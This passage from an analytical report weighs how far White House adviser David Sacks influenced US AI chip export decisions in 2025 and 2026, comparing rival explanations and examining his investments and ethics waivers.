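"The proper chip restrictions are in place," Bessent said on 20 November, "and the remote access has been curtailed." The rule on renting had been in force for one day, and existing data centres had almost three months left to get a licence. Bessent had complained that the government was slow to act against Megaspeed, a company it was already investigating, and new rules alone would not fix that.

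## How much of the policy was Sacks's doing

Sacks influenced a chip decision if the decision, its timing or its terms would have been different without him. Urging the president to do what he already intended doesn't count. By this test, Sacks probably made the most difference to the terms of the Emirati deal, and some difference to the H20 and H200 approvals. There is little sign that he changed the April restriction, the payments or the refusal to approve Blackwell chips.

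| Decision | Sacks's stated position | Others in favour | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Defended it afterwards | Warren, Hawley, Moolenaar | Nvidia | Nvidia needed a licence |
| Repeal of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | In favour | Nvidia, Commerce Department, foreign governments | Biden's former officials | Enforcement dropped at once; formal repeal in November 2026 |
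| Gulf deals, May 2025 | In favour, with guarantees to follow | Witkoff, Huang, Gulf governments | Feith, until Trump fired him; several senior officials | Main licences in November 2025 |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | In favour | Huang, Lutnick, Bessent | Moolenaar, leading Democrats, former officials | Permission to sell, but few sales |
| Payments, August and December 2025 | No clear position | Trump | Democrats, Nvidia's lawyers | Nvidia never paid the 15%; the 25% became a tariff |
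| Refusal of Blackwell, October 2025 | Against selling the "latest and greatest"; unclear on a reduced version | Rubio, Greer, Lutnick | Huang | No sale |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | In favour | Huang | McGuire, lawmakers of both parties | Permission to sell, but few shipments |

Sacks publicly supported at least five of these seven decisions, but this is limited evidence that he influenced them. He defended opposite policies on the H20 within three months, so he may have been supporting whatever the administration had already decided.

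The Trump administration would almost certainly have rescinded the diffusion rule even without Sacks. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Nvidia had "lobbied furiously" against sweeping global controls before Trump had staffed the relevant offices. The Commerce Department also condemned the rule before Sacks did.

### What the reporting supports

The evidence of Sacks's influence is strongest for the Emirati deal. In the dispute The New York Times described in September 2025, Witkoff might have prevailed without Sacks, but the argument for leaving the security guarantees until later came from Sacks.

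Even here, other accounts divide the credit differently. Deccan Herald's *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry*, a reprinted New York Times article from August 2025, reports that Huang travelled to the Middle East with Trump and helped him negotiate the sale of 500,000 chips to the UAE. It does not mention Sacks, but this is weak evidence against his involvement because the article is about the president and chief executives, not aides. The article does show that Huang also had a part in the deal.

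Accounts of the H20 reversal also differ on Sacks's role. The Times report, as summarised by OODA Loop, credited Huang with winning the reversal "with help from" an investor turned White House insider. *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia* (Nolan, 2025) names Sacks as one of the allies Huang worked with closely, while Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change to Huang's personal lobbying alone. None of these accounts establishes that Trump would have refused Huang without Sacks's support.

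Later events suggest that Sacks's influence had limits. Trump agreed to the sales in July, but the administration issued no licences for several weeks. According to the August Times article, Huang went back to the White House that month, Trump asked for a share of the revenue, and Nvidia had its licences two days later. Huang probably would not have needed to return if Sacks could have got the Commerce Department to issue the licences himself.

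The testimony of December 2026 adds little about Sacks. Huang and Teter described the bargaining over the H200 payment as a matter between Trump and Huang. When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, Warren said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also planned to question Lutnick about the sales (Scripps News, 2026, *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny*). Lutnick's department issues the licences, but he may not be the one who persuaded the president to adopt the policy.

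### Whose words they were

Similarities between Sacks's statements and official documents are another possible sign of his influence. In July 2025 he said, "We want the whole world using the American tech stack," as quoted in Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saw GPU Future While Others Chased CPUs*. The AI action plan and the order setting up the export programme, both published that month, based policy on the same idea.

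But others used the phrase too. Nvidia shared a clip of Sacks that July with the comment "Washington gets it", and added that winning meant "making the American stack the global standard", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Says 'Washington Gets It'*. Lutnick talked about the American technology stack the same month. At an Nvidia conference in Washington, Huang said "we want the world to be built on the American tech stack", Quartz reported. The shared vocabulary shows that they agreed, and perhaps that they talked to each other, but it can't show who had the idea first.

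The January 2026 rule on the H200 is more useful for judging Sacks's influence, because outsiders can compare its details with what he wanted. It let China buy better chips, as he had urged, but it also capped the number and borrowed from the GAIN AI Act, which he had just helped to defeat. He seems to have won the argument over whether to sell the chips, but not to have controlled the terms of sale.

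### What an adviser without legal power could do

Sacks could not approve a licence, but he could help draft policies that others had to carry out. Besides the action plan, he helped shape a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, so he evidently could not get Trump to accept it until the president was ready.

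He also had a large audience of his own. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts took part in interviews with Vice-President JD Vance and Huang at the July 2025 event where Trump presented the action plan. Few White House advisers question the head of a company on stage about a policy they are helping to write affecting that company. The podcast and his television interviews let him put his case to Trump's supporters and donors as well as to officials.

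His closest ally on the staff was Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who became the senior White House policy adviser on AI in January 2025. Krishnan travelled to the Gulf before Trump's visit that May and negotiated with the Saudi crown prince. He helped write the action plan and shared Sacks's view that market share would decide who won the AI race. In December 2025 Trump said that without Krishnan "things on AI would not function well", and credited him with leading the work on that month's executive order.

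Sacks worked in government only part-time, so he needed someone like Krishnan to follow up on his ideas. Some of what outsiders attribute to Sacks may therefore have been Krishnan's work, which makes Sacks's own contribution harder to isolate.

Sacks may also have influenced meetings he did not attend, though this kind of influence leaves few records. Transformer reported that people around Trump were reluctant to contradict the "Huang and Sacks house view". If so, some objections may never have reached the president.

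### Huang, Trump, Lutnick and the trade talks

The main rival explanation is Huang's direct relationship with Trump, which developed quickly. Trump told an audience in July 2025 that he had once considered breaking up Nvidia, and recalled asking an adviser, "What the hell is Nvidia? I've never heard of it before." Then, he said, he "got to know Jensen". Within weeks they were haggling over percentages in the Oval Office. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the Times that chief executives had decided their best strategy was a direct relationship with the president.

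Trump's relationship with Huang did not depend on Sacks staying in his post. Chen reports in *From Missing Name to Main Character* that in May 2026, two months after Sacks left, Trump picked Huang at the last minute to fly with him to Beijing on Air Force One. That November, Trump dialled into a Nvidia board meeting to argue for Huang's reinstatement, Mollman writes in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, citing a Semafor report. A source told The Business Times that Trump saw working closely with Huang as the best way to protect national security (*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump*, 2026).

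Still, Huang's access did not always get him what he wanted. The government restricted the H20 in April, days after he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, and Sacks defended the decision. Huang also failed to get a less powerful version of Blackwell approved for China. In July, the government reversed the H20 restriction with Sacks's support. His support may explain the reversal, but so may progress in the trade talks over those three months.

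The talks explain the timing of the H20 reversal fairly well, since Lutnick and Bessent both linked it to them. They don't explain the Gulf deals or the repeal of the diffusion rule, which did not involve a bargain with Beijing. They also don't easily explain the H200 approval, because Trump already had his truce with Xi when he made it. Sacks's influence is therefore more plausible in that case. Officials justified the sale mainly with his argument about competing with Huawei, and Bloomberg Law's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) describes the approval as part of an effort he backed. But Huang had met Trump five days before the announcement, so it is impossible to say whether he or Sacks mattered more.

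Trump's own preferences may matter more than either. In August 2025 he volunteered that he might let Nvidia sell China a weaker version of its newest chip for the right price. He said of Huang, "I think he's coming to see me again about that." Jimmy Goodrich of RAND said the chip industry was on a "roller-coaster ride" with Trump because the president was dealing with issues as they came up.

If Trump was inclined to allow sales, the advisers who most clearly changed the outcome were those who stopped him, as Rubio, Greer and Lutnick reportedly did over Blackwell chips in October. The case that they influenced that decision is at least as strong as the case that Sacks influenced any of the others.

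Of the officials, Lutnick is the one on whom Sacks's influence is hardest to judge. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Lutnick suggested that DeepSeek had evaded US export controls and promised a "very strong" response. Six months later he was defending H20 sales. Sacks may have helped change his mind, but so may the trade talks or a wish to agree with the president.

A broader explanation is that the technology industry got what it wanted, regardless of who represented it. The BusinessWorld opinion column *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) observed that Sacks justified the order against state AI laws by warning that China might "race ahead", in the same week that Trump agreed to sell China better chips. The two positions are inconsistent, although Sacks would say that both policies helped American companies compete. The column's title overstates the industry's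 influence, because Nvidia did not get the Blackwell sales it wanted, and Microsoft and Amazon lost when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act.

### What happened after he left

The policy mostly continued after Sacks stepped down in March 2026, which suggests that it didn't depend on him. BIS was still approving H200 buyers in July, and it exempted G42 from licensing the same month. By then other people had their own reasons to continue the policy, including the UAE's help in the war with Iran.

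His departure is a poor test, however, because he kept access to Trump. In May 2026 Trump withdrew a planned executive order on AI after Sacks raised the industry's concerns, according to a Politico headline that TBPN relayed in *Sacks Spikes AI EO*. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, credits a wider group of rich technology executives and investors. Either way, Sacks apparently remained an effective advocate without the title of AI czar. The H200 approvals also followed a rule that BIS had issued while he was in office, which officials could apply without his further help.

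The administration tightened its policy in November 2026, after both Sacks and Krishnan (who left on 30 June) had gone. Perhaps they would have resisted the limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. But the new rule also came during the scandal at Nvidia and, as PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) noted, amid growing questions about how the Commerce Department had allowed loopholes in the controls. Those pressures might have produced the same rule even if Sacks had still been in the White House.

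### His investments and the waivers

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own investments. An agency can grant a waiver, however, if it judges that the official's interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the work. The White House granted Sacks waivers for both his AI and his cryptocurrency work.

The crypto waiver came first, in March 2025. Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. He kept stakes in private crypto companies that made up less than 3.8% of his total investments. He had not published that total, so readers could not work out what the stakes were worth. If the total were $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million.

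In June a White House memo indicated that Sacks was also selling his holdings in leading AI and cloud companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Axios 2025). NPR reported that he sold his Amazon holdings too. But public documents showed that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

Warren had raised questions earlier, in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published that May. She asked whether the office had supported the crypto waiver and whether it would seek Sacks's consent to release his confidential financial disclosure. She also cited a press report that Trump's team had scaled back the job because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or go through Senate confirmation. The letter went to Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, who was also acting director of the ethics office after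 Trump fired its Senate-confirmed director.

The eight lawmakers who wrote to Sacks in September about his working days were also concerned that he might stay in government too long. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, cited a White House colleague's reported remark that Sacks had "no intention of leaving". The law lets special government employees take pay from private employers because they serve only briefly, so a longer stay would have undermined the reason for the exception.

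The dispute reached a much wider public at the end of November 2025, when The New York Times published an investigation into Sacks's holdings. It found that Sacks or Craft had stakes in 438 software and hardware companies that presented themselves as AI businesses, though AI was not necessarily their main product. Gizmodo used the figure in the title of its article, *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work*. The figure measures how many companies might gain from favourable AI policy, but not how much money was at stake.

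Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR the waivers were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The advocacy group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign, according to Common Dreams' *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. Its researcher Jon Golinger wanted Congress to reform or abolish the special-employee category.

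Sacks said the Times had spent months pursuing accusations it could not support, and his lawyers accused the paper of ignoring ethics guidance, according to The Block's *David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025). On his podcast he said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". The Times stood by its reporting. Dozens of his friends in the technology industry defended him on X. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary", which may be a good reason to want Sacks in government but is irrelevant to whether his waivers were sound.

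Sacks's best defence was that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Approval from outside the White House would be significant, but the crypto waiver records only that the White House consulted the office, and states that the final decision belonged to the White House.

### Whether money moved the chip policy

Sacks could plausibly have gained from his work on AI and crypto in general. An order protecting AI startups from state regulation makes them more valuable, and he and Craft had stakes in hundreds of companies that might benefit. In *The Atlantic*, George Packer described the technology industry's alliance with Trump as lucrative for venture capitalists and the president, according to Spokane Public Radio's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026).

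Sacks's investments have a much weaker connection with chip exports. An American AI startup gains little when Nvidia sells H200s to Alibaba, and it may lose if chips become scarcer or a Chinese competitor improves. Sacks also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American startups priority over Chinese buyers. His investments don't explain why he went from defending the H20 restriction to defending sales, since he was reducing his AI holdings at the time. Exports might have made his remaining stakes more valuable by contributing to a general AI boom, but so might almost any policy the industry liked.

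Bannon, who opposed Sacks on most AI questions, told NPR that he objected mainly to Sacks's judgement, not his conflicts of interest. On chip exports that is the stronger criticism, because outsiders can check Sacks's predictions about Huawei and Beijing but not his motives. The waivers would still matter even if his investments never changed a decision, because the conflict-of-interest law restricts what officials may work on so that the public does not have to guess their motives.
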